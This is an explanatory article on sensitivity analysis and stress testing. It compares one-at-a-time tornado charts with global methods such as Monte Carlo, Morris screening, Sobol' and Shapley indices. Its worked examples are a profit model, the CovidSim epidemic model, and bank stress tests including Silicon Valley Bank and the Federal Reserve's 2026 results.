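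Most of these surveys come from a small group of researchers who develop or promote global methods, and Saltelli co-authored several. These researchers have an interest in finding bad practice, although counting methods leaves limited room for bias. The two health reviews, which aren't about the merits of the methods, also found one-at-a-time tests in nearly nine out of ten models.

In those health reviews, though, the analyses of 31 of the 37 heart-failure models and 47% of the German models also included a probabilistic analysis, which runs the model many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs. A modeller who does both gets a reasonable estimate of the total spread from the random draws and uses the tornado chart only to rank the inputs. Strong interactions between inputs can still make that ranking wrong.

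### The case for one change at a time

The method appeals partly because it needs few runs. Ten inputs need 21 runs, while the typical random simulation in Lo Piano and Benini's sample used 10,000. The difference doesn't matter for a spreadsheet, but a model that takes a day to run would need three weeks for 21 runs and 27 years for 10,000.

The results are also easy to interpret. If only one input has moved and the output changes, that input is the cause, "at least at that location in input space" (*Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences*, 2020). Anyone with the model can repeat the run and check the number. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* also notes that a model is less likely to crash when only one input differs from a base case known to run. Saltelli and colleagues regard crashes as a reason to move inputs together, because doing so almost always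 exposes errors in the model. They also suspect that some modellers avoid global methods because an honest test of all the inputs can produce a range too wide to please whoever commissioned the forecast.

The National Credit Union Administration supervises US credit unions, which are banks owned by their members. *Sensitivity Analysis*, part of the agency's guide for examiners, says that sensitivity testing "should only be applied to one assumption at a time". Its example is the rate at which members withdraw deposits that have no fixed term. A credit union would raise and lower its assumed rate by 10%, 25% and 50%, and compare each result with the base case. If a change has a disproportionate effect, managers should document, monitor and test that assumption more closely. The results go to the board or to the committee that manages the credit union's assets and liabilities.

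NCUA's instruction to change one assumption at a time makes sense because it wants managers to find out which assumptions most influence their measures of interest rate risk. A board can act more easily on a finding that withdrawals matter most than on a large set of simulated results. Testing three sizes of change in each direction also gives managers more information than the two ends of a tornado bar. If a 50% change does much more than five times the damage of a 10% change, the response isn't linear. But a credit union also needs a joint scenario to learn what happens if withdrawals speed up while borrowers repay their loans more slowly.

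One-at-a-time analysis is enough when the output is close to a sum of separate effects, or when the reader only wants to know what a modest change in one input would do. It can also show that an input matters, but it isn't a safe way to dismiss one, as the currency example shows. The lowest and highest results from single changes are not the limits of the forecast.

An analyst who isn't sure whether the effects add up can check with little work by moving a few inputs to the bad ends of their ranges together and comparing the combined effect with the sum of their separate effects. For price and volume, the gap is $100,000, a quarter of the forecast profit, which is large enough to justify testing them together.

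## Changing all inputs together

The planners can check the worst combination of price and volume with one extra run. To cover the full range of combinations of price, unit cost and volume, they need a method that changes all three at once. The usual starting point is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws input values at random. Many of the health models used it alongside one-at-a-time tests.

### Monte Carlo simulation

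The planners first have to decide how likely each value in a range is. The simplest choice is a uniform distribution, which makes every value in the range equally likely. They also assume, for now, that the drivers are independent, so knowing the price would give them no information about unit cost. Fixed cost stays at $800,000 because it hardly varies.

The computer draws one value for each driver and calculates the profit. The first draw might be a price of $48, a unit cost of $36 and a volume of 110,000, which gives a profit of $520,000. The computer stores that figure and repeats the process, perhaps 10,000 times.

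The average profit is about $400,000, with a standard deviation of about $390,000. Profit is below the lender's $250,000 in about 37% of runs, and the company makes a loss in about 16%. The tornado chart ran from a loss of $100,000 to a profit of $900,000, but about a fifth of the simulated profits lie outside those limits because several drivers can be good or bad in the same run.

Another random sample would give slightly different figures. With 10,000 runs, the average profit typically has a sampling error of about $3,900, and halving that takes four times as many runs. The error doesn't depend directly on the number of inputs, which is the method's main advantage over a grid. Trying every combination of five values for each of ten inputs would take almost 10 million runs. Random draws leave clusters and gaps, so many analysts use quasi-random sequences, which place new points based on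 the earlier ones to spread them more evenly.

A histogram of the 10,000 profits is only an uncertainty analysis on its own. Kozlova and Yeomans don't count a simulation as global sensitivity analysis unless the analyst also relates the outputs to the inputs. One way to do this is Monte Carlo filtering. The planners would split the runs into those with profits below $250,000 and the rest, then compare the prices, unit costs and volumes in the two groups. A driver whose values differ clearly between the groups helps determine whether the company meets the lender's condition.

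### Morris screening

A model with dozens of inputs may be too slow for thousands of runs. Morris screening, which the statistician Max Morris published in 1991, uses far fewer runs to find the inputs that an analyst can safely ignore.

The analyst rescales every input so that its range runs from 0 to 1, picks a random starting point and runs the model. The next run changes one input by a fixed step, Δ. The change in the output divided by Δ is the input's elementary effect at that point:

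elementary effect of X_i = [f(X_i + Δ, other inputs unchanged) − f(X_i, other inputs unchanged)] / Δ

The analyst then changes a second input without resetting the first, and continues until every input has changed once. For k inputs, this takes k + 1 runs and gives one elementary effect per input. Repeating it from r starting points takes r(k + 1) runs. Each step changes only one input, as in a tornado chart, but the steps start from many different combinations of input values.

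The mean of an input's elementary effects measures its overall influence. Their spread shows whether the influence depends on where the inputs are. With starting points spread evenly over the planners' ranges, the profit model would give these results:

| Driver | Mean elementary effect | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $1,000,000 | $115,000 |
| Unit cost | −$760,000 | $88,000 |
| Volume | $480,000 | $145,000 |
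| Fixed cost | −$32,000 | $0 |

Apart from their signs, the means match the swings in the tornado chart, because profit changes linearly with each driver when the others are held fixed. The chart does not show the standard deviations. Fixed cost has the same effect whatever the values of the other drivers, so its standard deviation is zero, and its small mean confirms that the planners can leave it at its base value. Volume has the largest standard deviation because an extra sale is worth $3.20 at the thinnest margin in the ranges and $20.80 at the widest.

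A large spread can come from an interaction or from a curved response to the input, and the method doesn't distinguish between them. The plain mean can also be close to zero for an input that raises the output in some places and lowers it in others, so analysts usually average the absolute values instead. This average would detect the influence of both inputs in Y = X1 × X2, which one-at-a-time analysis missed.

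Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, tried the method on a model of how metals resist deformation. The model had ten uncertain inputs, and screening them from four starting points took 44 runs. The screening identified the same three inputs as a much more computationally demanding analysis, although the evidence for the third was fairly weak. Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues (2021), in *The future of sensitivity analysis*, warn that the choice of step size can profoundly affect the results of methods of this type and that analysts generally overlook it.

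### First-order and total indices

Planners can answer their question about market research more directly with variance-based indices. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. Analysts use it because, when inputs are independent, the variance of the output splits exactly into a part for each input, a part for each pair, and parts for larger groups. These indices are also called Sobol' indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', who set out the full method in 1993.

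The first-order index of an input X_i is

S_i = Var(E[Y|X_i]) / Var(Y)

E[Y|X_i] is the average output when X_i has a particular value and everything else varies. At a price of $45, for example, the average profit over all unit costs and volumes is a loss of $100,000. At $55 it is a profit of $900,000, and it rises in a straight line between the two. The variance of a uniform distribution is its width squared divided by 12, so the variance of these averages is $1,000,000² / 12. Dividing by the total variance, about $390,000², gives 55%.

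The same calculation gives 32% for unit cost and 13% for volume. Interactions account for the last 1% (the figures add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding).

S_i is also the share of the variance that the planners could expect to remove by learning the true value of X_i. Knowing next year's price exactly would remove 55% of the variance, but the standard deviation would fall by only a third, from $390,000 to about $263,000. Because variance is based on squared deviations, it also makes the differences between drivers look larger. Price has about twice the swing of volume in the tornado chart but more than four times its share of the variance.

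The total index adds every interaction that involves the input:

T_i = 1 − Var(E[Y|all inputs except X_i]) / Var(Y)

The fraction on the right is the share of the variance that knowing all the other inputs would remove, and T_i is the share that would remain. If T_i is close to zero, the analyst can fix X_i at any value in its range with little effect on the variance. A small S_i isn't enough to justify this, because an input can have no effect on average and still matter through interactions. In Y = X1 × X2, both first-order indices are zero and both total indices are 100%.

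For volume, T_i is about 14% and S_i about 13%, so interactions add little to the variance. Over the whole input space, the typical interaction is about $42,000, roughly a ninth of the total standard deviation and therefore about 1% of the variance. The planners found a larger gap of $100,000 because they moved price and volume to their bad ends together, which is a corner of the ranges. Even with a small interaction share, they can't add up separate effects when they test a severe scenario.

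### Estimating the indices with two matrices

The profit formula is simple enough that an analyst can calculate its indices by hand. For most models, the analyst has to estimate the indices from runs. Doing this directly would be slow, because the analyst would have to fix the price at one value, run a full simulation to get an average, and repeat this for hundreds of prices and then for every other input.

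The usual shortcut starts with two independent random samples, A and B. Each is a table with N rows, one for each run, and k columns, one for each input. The analyst then makes k hybrid tables, each a copy of A with one column taken from B. One row of the profit model might look like this:

| Sample | Price | Unit cost | Volume | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $48 | $36 | 110,000 | $520,000 |
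| B | $53 | $40 | 90,000 | $370,000 |
| A with price from B | $53 | $36 | 110,000 | $1,070,000 |

The first and third rows differ only in price, so the $550,000 difference between their profits is due to price. Averaging the squares of such differences over all N rows and halving the result gives the variance that price causes when the other inputs stay fixed. Dividing that variance by the total variance gives T_i.

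The second and third rows have only the price in common. If price matters a lot on its own, their profits will tend to be high or low together, and if it doesn't, they will be unrelated. The strength of that relationship gives S_i. In symbols, with f(A) for the outputs from sample A and A_i for the hybrid table for input i:

S_i ≈ average of f(B) × [f(A_i) − f(A)] / Var(Y)

T_i ≈ average of [f(A) − f(A_i)]² / (2 × Var(Y))

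The analyst runs the model on every row of A, B and the k hybrids, for a total of N(k + 2) runs. With N = 10,000, the profit model needs 50,000 runs. A model with 30 inputs needs 32,000 runs even with N = 1,000, which is too many if the model is slow.

Puy, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, compared eight formulas for the last step, calculating T_i, on randomly generated test functions with 3 to 100 inputs. The formula above was among the most accurate, both for ranking the inputs and for approximating the true values. Several others were considerably less accurate, so a report should name the formula it used.

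### When price and unit cost move together

So far the planners have treated price and unit cost as independent. That would be wrong for a company that passes its suppliers' price changes on to its customers. Suppose the two have a correlation of 0.8, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The ranges and uniform distributions stay the same.

A high unit cost now usually comes with a high price, so the margin varies less. The standard deviation of profit falls from $390,000 to about $223,000, and the chance of profit falling below the lender's $250,000 threshold drops from 37% to roughly 25%. Volume causes as much variance as before, but its share of the total rises from 13% to about 39% because the total is smaller.

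Correlation can also widen the forecast range. If competitors tended to force prices down when suppliers raised theirs, giving a correlation of −0.8, the standard deviation would be about $505,000. Assuming independence can therefore understate the uncertainty.

The indices for price and unit cost become hard to interpret when the two are correlated. Each extra dollar of unit cost now comes with about $1.05 of extra price on average, so learning the unit cost barely changes the expected margin, and the first-order index for unit cost drops from 32% to below 1%. But if the planners already know the price, learning the unit cost too removes about another 35% of the variance. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) explains more generally that with dependent inputs, the variance no longer splits up in a unique way, so an index is no longer the percentage of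 the variance due to its input.

Shapley effects divide the variance differently, using a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the inputs take the place of the players. An input's Shapley effect is the amount of variance removed by learning its true value, averaged over every possible order in which the planners could learn the inputs' values one at a time.

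Learning unit cost removes almost nothing in the half of the orders where the planners learn it before price, and about 35% in the half where they learn it after, for an average of about 18%. Learning price removes about 26% if it comes before unit cost and about 60% if it comes after, for an average of 43%.

| Driver | First-order index, independent | First-order index, correlated | Shapley effect, correlated |
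|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 55% | 26% | 43% |
| Unit cost | 32% | below 1% | 18% |
| Volume | 13% | 39% | 39% |

(The correlated figures for price and unit cost assume that, on average, each rises with the other in roughly a straight line.)

Volume can therefore be the least important driver, the most important or a close second, depending on the correlation and the index, even though the formula and all three ranges stay the same. The planners can't find the right ranking from the model alone and need evidence on how price and unit cost have moved in the past.

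The general formula for the Shapley effect of input i, with p inputs in all, is

Sh_i = (1/p) × sum over all sets u without i of [v(u and i) − v(u)] / C(p − 1, |u|)

Here v(u) is Var(E[Y|inputs in u]), |u| is the number of inputs in u, and C(p − 1, |u|) is the number of sets of that size. Dividing the result by Var(Y) gives the percentages in the table. Francom and Nachtsheim recommend Shapley effects for dependent inputs because they still add up to the total variance. But they take a lot of computation, since even ten inputs have 1,024 possible sets. An input that isn't in the formula would also get a share if it was correlated with price, so a large Shapley effect doesn't prove that controlling the input would change the output.

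The planners could avoid most of these difficulties by treating the margin as a single driver. Margin and volume are independent, and their ordinary indices are 61% and 39%, with interactions below 1%. This doesn't show whether to research prices or costs, but if the two move together, the planners should probably study the margin anyway.

### The CovidSim epidemic model

CovidSim, a model from Imperial College London, simulates how a disease spreads between individuals in homes, schools, universities and workplaces. Its forecasts influenced the UK government's decision in March 2020 to try to suppress COVID-19. The forecasts for each policy used fixed input values. In 2021, researchers outside the Imperial team published an analysis of how much the results depended on those values.

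The code had 940 input parameters, far too many to vary. Many, such as those for vaccination, had no role in simulating COVID-19. With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers chose 60 for exploratory tests and kept 19 for the final analysis. They gave each one a uniform distribution, with limits from data or expert opinion. Their method started with a few runs and added more only for inputs that turned out to matter, so 3,000 runs were enough for each of two scenarios. The two-matrix scheme would have needed 21,000 runs for 19 inputs with N = 1,000.

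Three inputs caused about half of the variance in predicted deaths in one scenario and about two thirds in the other. They were the latent period (the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious), the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before people with symptoms isolated. The latent period dominated only at the beginning. Interactions between inputs accounted for roughly 10% to 20% of the variance.

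The researchers measured amplification by comparing the standard deviations of the inputs and the predictions, each as a percentage of its mean. The inputs averaged about 20%. Predicted deaths came to 61% in the scenario with stricter control of the epidemic, about three times the input uncertainty, and 39% in the other, about twice. In the stricter scenario, the average prediction was almost double the Imperial team's original 8,700 deaths, and the distribution had a long tail of much higher predictions.

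A threefold amplification of uncertainty does not prove that a model is bad. The profit formula amplifies uncertainty almost thirteenfold by the same measure because its margin is thin. Its inputs have an average relative spread of about 8%, while profit has a relative spread of 98%. Small differences in how fast an infection spreads can also produce large differences in deaths, because epidemics grow exponentially at first.

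More seriously, the range of predicted deaths did not include the UK's actual death toll in either scenario. The analysis varied 19 inputs but held fixed the model's structure and scenario settings such as the basic reproduction number (how many people each case infects at the start), so it could not correct errors in those. The Imperial report had not claimed to predict the death toll months ahead, and its main message was that the country would need several measures at once.

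### Whether different methods rank inputs alike

An analyst who picks one global method needs to know whether another would give a different answer. *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* (Newman, Naha and colleagues, 2025) applied seven methods to three environmental models, mostly with 10,000 runs each. The models simulated river flow, phosphorus in water and barley growth, with 6 to 13 uncertain inputs. The methods included Morris screening, Sobol' indices and several kinds of regression.

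The rankings were similar: Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, was between 0.80 and 0.89 for the main output of each model. In the river model, a simple linear regression was enough to identify the two inputs that mattered, although it explained only about 30% of the variation in the output.

The methods differed more on how much each input mattered. In the phosphorus model, the total indices, rescaled to add up to 100%, gave 54% to a parameter for how slowly groundwater drains and 14% to the phosphorus concentration in the groundwater. Linear regression gave each 25%. A manager using the total indices would put most of the research money into groundwater drainage, while one using the regression might divide it equally between the two. The ranking in this model also changed with the day of the year, because different processes control the water in dry and wet weather.

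Methods can also disagree because they measure different things. In the metal model, Francom and Nachtsheim found that one input caused about 70% of the variance on its own, and two others about 10% and 5%. They then calculated the delta index, which measures how far the output's whole probability distribution shifts, on average, when the analyst fixes an input. The same input ranked first, but the next two swapped places. Neither ranking is wrong, because an input can change the shape of a distribution without changing its variance much.

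Earlier research found that some measures of the pattern in a plot of output against input need little computation and give much the same ranking of inputs as the total index. *An Adjusted Ersatz Discrepancy for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) points out that one such measure was proposed without a theory of what it estimates or when to trust its ranking. In *Beyond Global Importance*, Kozlova, Helo and colleagues (2026) propose an index from 0 to 1 for how much the importance of inputs changes across the input space. In nine test functions, the index revealed changes that a single set of global indices hid. The profit model has a mild version of this, since volume matters much more when the margin is wide than when it is thin.

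These comparisons support using almost any sound global method to find the top few inputs. They give much less support for quoting an input's share to the nearest percent, or for relying on the exact order of inputs with similar shares.

### Run time and emulators

Slow models are the most common practical obstacle. When a model is slow, analysts can use an emulator, which is a statistical approximation of the model that runs much faster. They run the real model on a limited number of well-spread input combinations, fit the emulator to the results, and calculate the sensitivity indices from the emulator.

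This can save a lot of computing. In Francom and Nachtsheim's tests, an emulator built from 1,000 runs of the metal model matched the indices from two million direct runs. It was the most accurate option until the number of runs reached the tens of thousands, when a direct method became more accurate. But that model has a smooth output and only ten inputs. An emulator could easily miss a sudden jump, such as the cost of the second shift in the factory example, if few of the original runs were near it.

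In *Good practice in sensitivity analysis for metrology*, a guide from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, Venton and Wright (2024) caution that the indices may describe the emulator and not the model, so their quality depends on how well the emulator fits. An analyst can check the fit by comparing its predictions with model runs that were not used to build the emulator. When only a few model runs are possible, Venton and Wright would still choose an emulator over indices calculated directly from those runs.

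### Estimates that have not settled

An estimated index has sampling error, and with too few runs it can be badly wrong. Shares should lie between 0 and 1, but estimates from small samples sometimes come out negative or above 1. Some analysts round these to 0 or 1. Venton and Wright advise against this, because nobody can tell from one unsettled estimate what value more runs would give.

An analyst can plot each sensitivity index against the number of runs and continue until the lines flatten. In a heart model with 14 inputs, the total indices were reasonably stable with sample sizes above 700. The analyst can also add a dummy input that the model doesn't use. Its true index is zero, so if its estimated index is 4%, the analyst has reason to doubt estimates of about that size for other inputs.

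The sample size needed depends on the model. For the river model, Newman and colleagues got much the same ranking from 3,000 runs as from 10,000. For the phosphorus and barley models, which had more inputs, the larger sample changed the ranking for some outputs.

### Invented input distributions

More runs can't correct a poor choice of distributions. The planners chose uniform distributions because they had no better information, but they might reasonably think that a price near $50 is more likely than one near $45 or $55. Suppose they use a triangular distribution for price, with the same end points and a peak at $50, and leave the other drivers uniform and independent. This halves the variance of price. Its share of the profit variance falls from 55% to 38%, and unit cost becomes the largest contributor at 44%. The largest contributor therefore depends on the shape chosen for price, and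 few planners could say with confidence which shape is right.

The right distribution also depends on the purpose. Venton and Wright give the example of a model that calculates the force needed to stretch a material. To learn how the model behaves in general, an engineer might treat every stiffness from nylon to tungsten carbide as equally likely. To decide what to control in a test on one batch of steel, the engineer should use the much narrower range for that batch.

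Newman and colleagues found the choice of ranges particularly critical. In the barley model, some combinations of inputs produced plants with an impossible amount of leaf, so the team narrowed the ranges and ran the analysis again. They also mention a more thorough approach of repeating the whole analysis with different plausible ranges and distributions to see whether the ranking holds. For the profit model, this would show the planners that price and unit cost can swap ranks, and that they should not drop either from their research based on one simulation.

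### Results that are hard to check

A lender can check the price bar in a tornado chart by putting two prices into the formula. To check that price has a 55% share, the lender would need the distributions, the correlations, the sampling method and software to repeat thousands of runs. Even a model's forecasts can be hard to reproduce. The researchers who tested CovidSim could match the original published results exactly in one cloud computing environment but not on a Linux machine.

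The percentages are also easy to misread. A 55% share means that price accounts for 55% of the variance in profit, not 55% of profit or a 55% chance of a price problem. It doesn't show whether a higher price raises or lowers profit. Surprisingly good years add to variance just as bad ones do, but the lender cares only about the bad ones. Kozlova and Yeomans find that global analyses have no standard chart and often come with only a bar chart of the indices, which doesn't show thresholds or the shape of the response.

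The planners can let others draw the same sample by publishing the distributions and correlations they assumed, the number of runs and the random seed. They could also show the lender a few complete runs, including some that miss the $250,000 limit, with the price, unit cost and volume in each. Anyone can recalculate those runs by hand and judge whether such a year could happen.

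## Building joint scenarios and working back from failure

A simulation might produce a year with a price of $46, a unit cost of $41 and sales of 85,000 units, which comes to a loss of $375,000, but it wouldn't show why all three drivers were unfavorable in the same year. In a scenario, the planners start with that explanation and derive the numbers from it.

### From a risk to a set of numbers

Suppose the company buys its parts abroad, while its main rival makes its own at home. The planners need a narrative of how a fall in the home currency would reduce the company's profit. Imported parts become more expensive while the rival's costs stay the same, so the rival cuts its price to win customers. The company has to cut its price too, and still loses sales.

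The narrative gives the direction of each change, but the planners still have to choose the sizes. If they take the bad end of each range, unit cost rises 10% to $41.80, price falls 10% to $45 and volume falls 20% to 80,000:

80,000 × ($45 − $41.80) − $800,000 = −$544,000

Adding the separate effects from the tornado chart predicts a loss of $720,000, which is $176,000 too much because it includes reduced margins on 20,000 units the company no longer sells. In other models, adding the separate effects would understate the loss. For example, a bank's losses can cut off its funding, which forces it to sell assets at low prices and lose more.

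In a recession, unit cost might instead fall by 5%, to $36.10. At the same price and volume, the company would then lose only $88,000. The $456,000 difference between the two scenarios comes entirely from whether unit cost rises or falls, which the forecaster can determine only from the narrative.

The Basel Committee's current guidelines require the same discipline from banks. The main variables in a scenario should be consistent with one another, and a narrative should explain how the scenario captures the bank's material risks. If a bank leaves out a material risk, it should document why.

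The planners also need to lay out the scenario over time, because the changes wouldn't all happen on 1 January. In a normal quarter the company sells 25,000 units and earns $100,000.

| Quarter | What changes | Profit for the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unit cost rises to $41.80 | $5,000 |
| 2 | Sales fall to 20,000 units | −$36,000 |
| 3 | Price falls to $45 | −$136,000 |
| 4 | Nothing further | −$136,000 |

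The first year's loss is $303,000. If nothing recovers, the second year's loss is the full $544,000. A test that covered only the first year would leave out almost two thirds of the two-year loss.

The knock-on effects come last. The company has broken the lender's $250,000 condition, so the lender may charge more interest or refuse to renew the loan. Suppliers who hear about it may want payment in advance. Bank supervisors call these feedback or second-round effects. In banking, such effects can spread from one institution to the wider economy and back.

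Managers will respond as well, and overly optimistic assumptions about their response are easy to miss. For example, the planners could assume that the company cuts its fixed costs by $200,000, which would reduce the full-year loss to $344,000. But the planners have already said that fixed costs can't move by more than 2%, so the scenario contradicts itself unless they explain in the narrative how the company gets out of its lease.

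### How severe a scenario can plausibly be

The Basel phrase "severe but plausible" sets no numerical threshold, so a bank's managers can reject almost any unpleasant scenario as implausible, and a zealous risk officer can defend including almost any catastrophe.

Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, proposed a formal version. The analyst measures how far each scenario is from normal conditions, sets a maximum distance, and searches for the worst result within it. The measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts in standard deviations and allows for correlation. For two drivers it is

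distance = √[(z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)]

where z₁ and z₂ are the number of standard deviations by which each driver differs from its average, and ρ is their correlation.

Each end of a uniform range is 1.73 standard deviations from the middle, so a price of $45 is 1.73 standard deviations below the middle of its range and a unit cost of $41.80 is 1.73 above. If price and cost are independent, their joint distance from the middle is 2.4. If their correlation is 0.8, the distance is 5.5, because the two normally move together and here they move in opposite directions. With the same correlation, the distance is only 1.8 if both fall to the bottom of their ranges.

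The correlation also changes the worst case. With volume at its base value and a maximum distance of 2.4, the search gives these results:

| | Independent | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Price in the worst case | $44.37 | $45.39 |
| Unit cost in the worst case | $41.25 | $37.64 |
| Loss | $488,000 | $25,000 |

In the correlated case, the most damaging plausible year combines a drop in price with a unit cost that barely falls. Few people would pick that combination by looking at the ends of the ranges. The search can also go slightly outside the planners' ranges, as it does with the price of $44.37, because it limits the joint distance and not each driver separately.

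Breuer and colleagues also worked out that when a scenario specifies only some of the drivers, the most plausible choice is to set each of the others to its expected value given the specified ones. Suppose a scenario specifies only a price of $45. With a correlation of 0.8, the expected unit cost is about $34.96, and the company makes $204,000. One-at-a-time analysis would leave unit cost at $38 and give a loss of $100,000. That scenario, which the tornado chart uses for its price bar, is less plausible than it looks, because its distance is 2.9, compared with 1.7 when unit cost adjusts.

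The correlation is the weak point because it usually comes from ordinary years. If price and unit cost followed a joint normal distribution, the chance of a year at a distance of at least 2.4 would be about 5%, and at least 5.5 about 1 in 3 million. A planner who believed the second figure would never test the currency scenario. Yet that scenario only requires a rival that doesn't import its parts, and the past correlation might come entirely from years when both firms faced the same costs.

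The Basel Committee's *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009), written during the financial crisis, warns that estimating the probability of a stress event in advance is problematic, because the statistical relationships behind the estimate tend to break down under stress. The Committee therefore wanted banks to give proper weight to expert judgment and to simulate scenarios in which the relationships built into their models fail. A distance limit is still useful for finding combinations that nobody thought of, but exceeding it is a poor reason to reject a scenario with a convincing narrative.

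### A reverse stress test

In a reverse stress test, the analyst chooses the failure before the scenario. Suppose the company has $300,000 in cash and can't borrow more. It runs out of money if it loses $300,000 in a year, treating profit as cash for simplicity. Setting profit to −$300,000 in the formula gives

volume × margin = $500,000

Every combination of volume and margin on that curve is a failure. To choose among them, the planners can calculate how far each is from normal conditions, using the most plausible mix of price and unit cost for each margin and treating volume as independent of price and unit cost.

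| Volume | Margin at which the cash runs out | Distance if price and cost are independent | Distance if their correlation is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $5.00 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| 80,000 | $6.25 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| 60,000 | $8.33 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 41,667 | $12.00 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

If price and cost are independent, the most likely way to fail is a thinner margin with sales almost unchanged. If they are correlated, the most likely of these four failures is a moderate fall in both margin and volume, and every failure that involves a thinner margin is less likely than it would be if they were independent. The planners can then write a narrative for the most likely failures. They might find that one depends on a single supplier and that a second supply contract would remove most of the risk.

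The definition of failure matters as much as the search for scenarios that cause it. If the lender can recall its loan when profit falls below $250,000, the company may fail long before it loses $300,000. At the base volume, a margin of $10.50 is enough to put profit below that limit.

A bank might start from insolvency, a breach of its required capital ratio, or running out of cash. The Basel Committee thought reverse tests especially useful for businesses that appear exceptionally profitable for their risk, new products that have never been through a bad period, and assets that have no ready market. A bank with a large holding of complex mortgage securities could have started from widespread losses on them, worked out what would cause those losses, and checked whether its hedges would still work when nobody was trading. Before the crisis, most senior managers saw little value in such an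 exercise because such losses seemed so remote.

Starting from failure lets managers study a disaster without first agreeing that it is likely. But the search can only find causes that the model includes, and the profit formula leaves out lenders, fires and lawsuits. In its exercise with 110 banks, the ECB asked for a geopolitical narrative as well as a calculation, which helps to bring in causes that a formula omits.

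### Banks' own tests before 2008

Bank stress tests had a poor record before the financial crisis. According to the Basel Committee, banks' "severe" scenarios typically produced losses of no more than one quarter's earnings, and usually much less. Banks used mild shocks, assumed the trouble would be short, and underestimated how far different markets would fall together.

Part of the cause was that banks took their scenarios from past market events and their correlations from a long stable period. Neither set of data included the new mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis. Banks often judged these securities by their credit ratings, as if they would behave like corporate bonds with the same rating.

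Much of the damage came from feedback. As homeowners defaulted, the prices of securities backed by their mortgages fell. Buyers couldn't tell what the securities contained and stopped trading. Banks then had to keep loans they had meant to sell, and began hoarding cash because they didn't know which other banks were in trouble. Investors who needed money sold whatever they still could, which spread the losses to unrelated markets. A test that raised only mortgage defaults would have captured only the first step.

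At some banks, retail lenders were cutting back on subprime mortgages while traders remained optimistic about securities backed by the same loans. Teams tested risks separately, and most banks had no test that combined them across the firm.

Finally, boards and senior managers often dismissed extreme or innovative scenarios as implausible, a problem that better mathematics wouldn't have fixed. Among banks with large exposures, those that fared comparatively well had senior managers who took an active interest in the tests and used them in decisions. The Committee drew these conclusions from discussions, questionnaires and supervisors' own knowledge, so it couldn't measure how much difference the managers' interest made. These banks may have fared better because they were well run in general, with better tests and better loans.

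### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

A supervisor's stress test can fail too. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee a large share of US mortgages. Their dedicated regulator used a detailed stress test to set their capital requirements, but the US government still had to take control of both companies in September 2008.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Frame, Gerardi and Willen reconstructed part of that test and found two main faults. The regulator had not re-estimated the model's parameters as new data came in, although mortgage lending was changing quickly, so the model predicted too few defaults. The scenario's path for house prices was also too mild.

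Either fault would have made the companies look safer than they were. Even if the scenario had been corrected to include a steeper fall in house prices, the model would still have underestimated how borrowers respond to one. The test was slow to change because the regulator had written it into a published regulation, an issue that has become relevant again in the United States.

### Silicon Valley Bank

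Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 because of a risk that supervisors understood well. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose sharply in 2022. Most of its deposits were above the insured limit, and when the bank sold bonds at a loss and tried to raise capital, customers withdrew $42 billion in a day.

Silicon Valley Bank was not yet part of the Federal Reserve's annual stress test, and the test would probably not have exposed the problem anyway. The Fed's main scenarios in those years were deep recessions with falling interest rates. Falling rates raise the value of long-term bonds, so the test would have shown a gain on the bank's bonds.

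One of the bank's own interest-rate tests showed the danger. The Fed's 2023 review of the failure found that the bank had repeatedly breached its own limit on how much value it could lose if rates rose. In 2022, managers assumed that customers would leave their deposits in place for longer, which reduced the measured risk without changing the bonds. They were right to question the deposit assumption, but they should have tested faster withdrawals. A joint scenario with higher rates and faster withdrawals would have combined the two things that brought the bank down.

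### The Federal Reserve's 2026 test

Each year the Federal Reserve tests how large US banks would fare in a hypothetical recession lasting nine quarters. It tested 32 banks in 2026, ten more than in 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

| | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 10% | 10% |
| Fall in economic output | 7.8% | 4.6% |
| Fall in house prices | 33% | 30% |
| Fall in commercial property prices | 30% | 39% |
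| Fall in share prices | 50% | 58% |
| Low point of 10-year government bond yield | 1.0% | 2.3% |

All 32 banks stayed above the required minimum core capital ratio of 4.5%. Their combined ratio fell from 12.8% to 11.2% at its lowest and recovered to 12.7% by the end. The fall of 1.6 percentage points was smaller than in recent years.

Individual banks' ratios vary much more than the total. In the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026), First Citizens has the lowest ratio, falling from 11.2% to 6.7%. Deutsche Bank's US arm has the largest fall, 8.2 points, but it starts at 22.6%, so its lowest ratio is still 14.4%. Charles Schwab stays above its starting ratio throughout.

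Projected losses total $708 billion. Credit cards account for $203 billion, about 17% of the money owed on them, and business loans for $158 billion. Ordinary home mortgages lose only 1.5% of their value even though house prices fall by 30%.

Against those losses, the models project $719 billion of revenue after running costs. Together, the banks therefore make a profit of $1.2 billion before tax during a severe recession, though 17 of the 32 make a loss. So the result depends about as much on the revenue forecast as on the loss forecast. If revenue after running costs were 10% lower, the banks would be $72 billion worse off before tax. That is almost 0.6% of their risk-weighted assets, equivalent to more than a third of the 1.6-point fall.

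Revenue also explains why the fall was smaller this year. The Federal Reserve reports that loan losses were higher than in 2025, because banks had lent about 10% more and some parts of the scenario were harsher. Higher interest income more than offset these losses. It came partly from the scenario's higher interest rates and partly from the banks' good results in 2025, which the models carry forward into the recession. Carrying those results forward is reasonable if the better earnings last, but it also means that a boom can improve the test results just before it ends.

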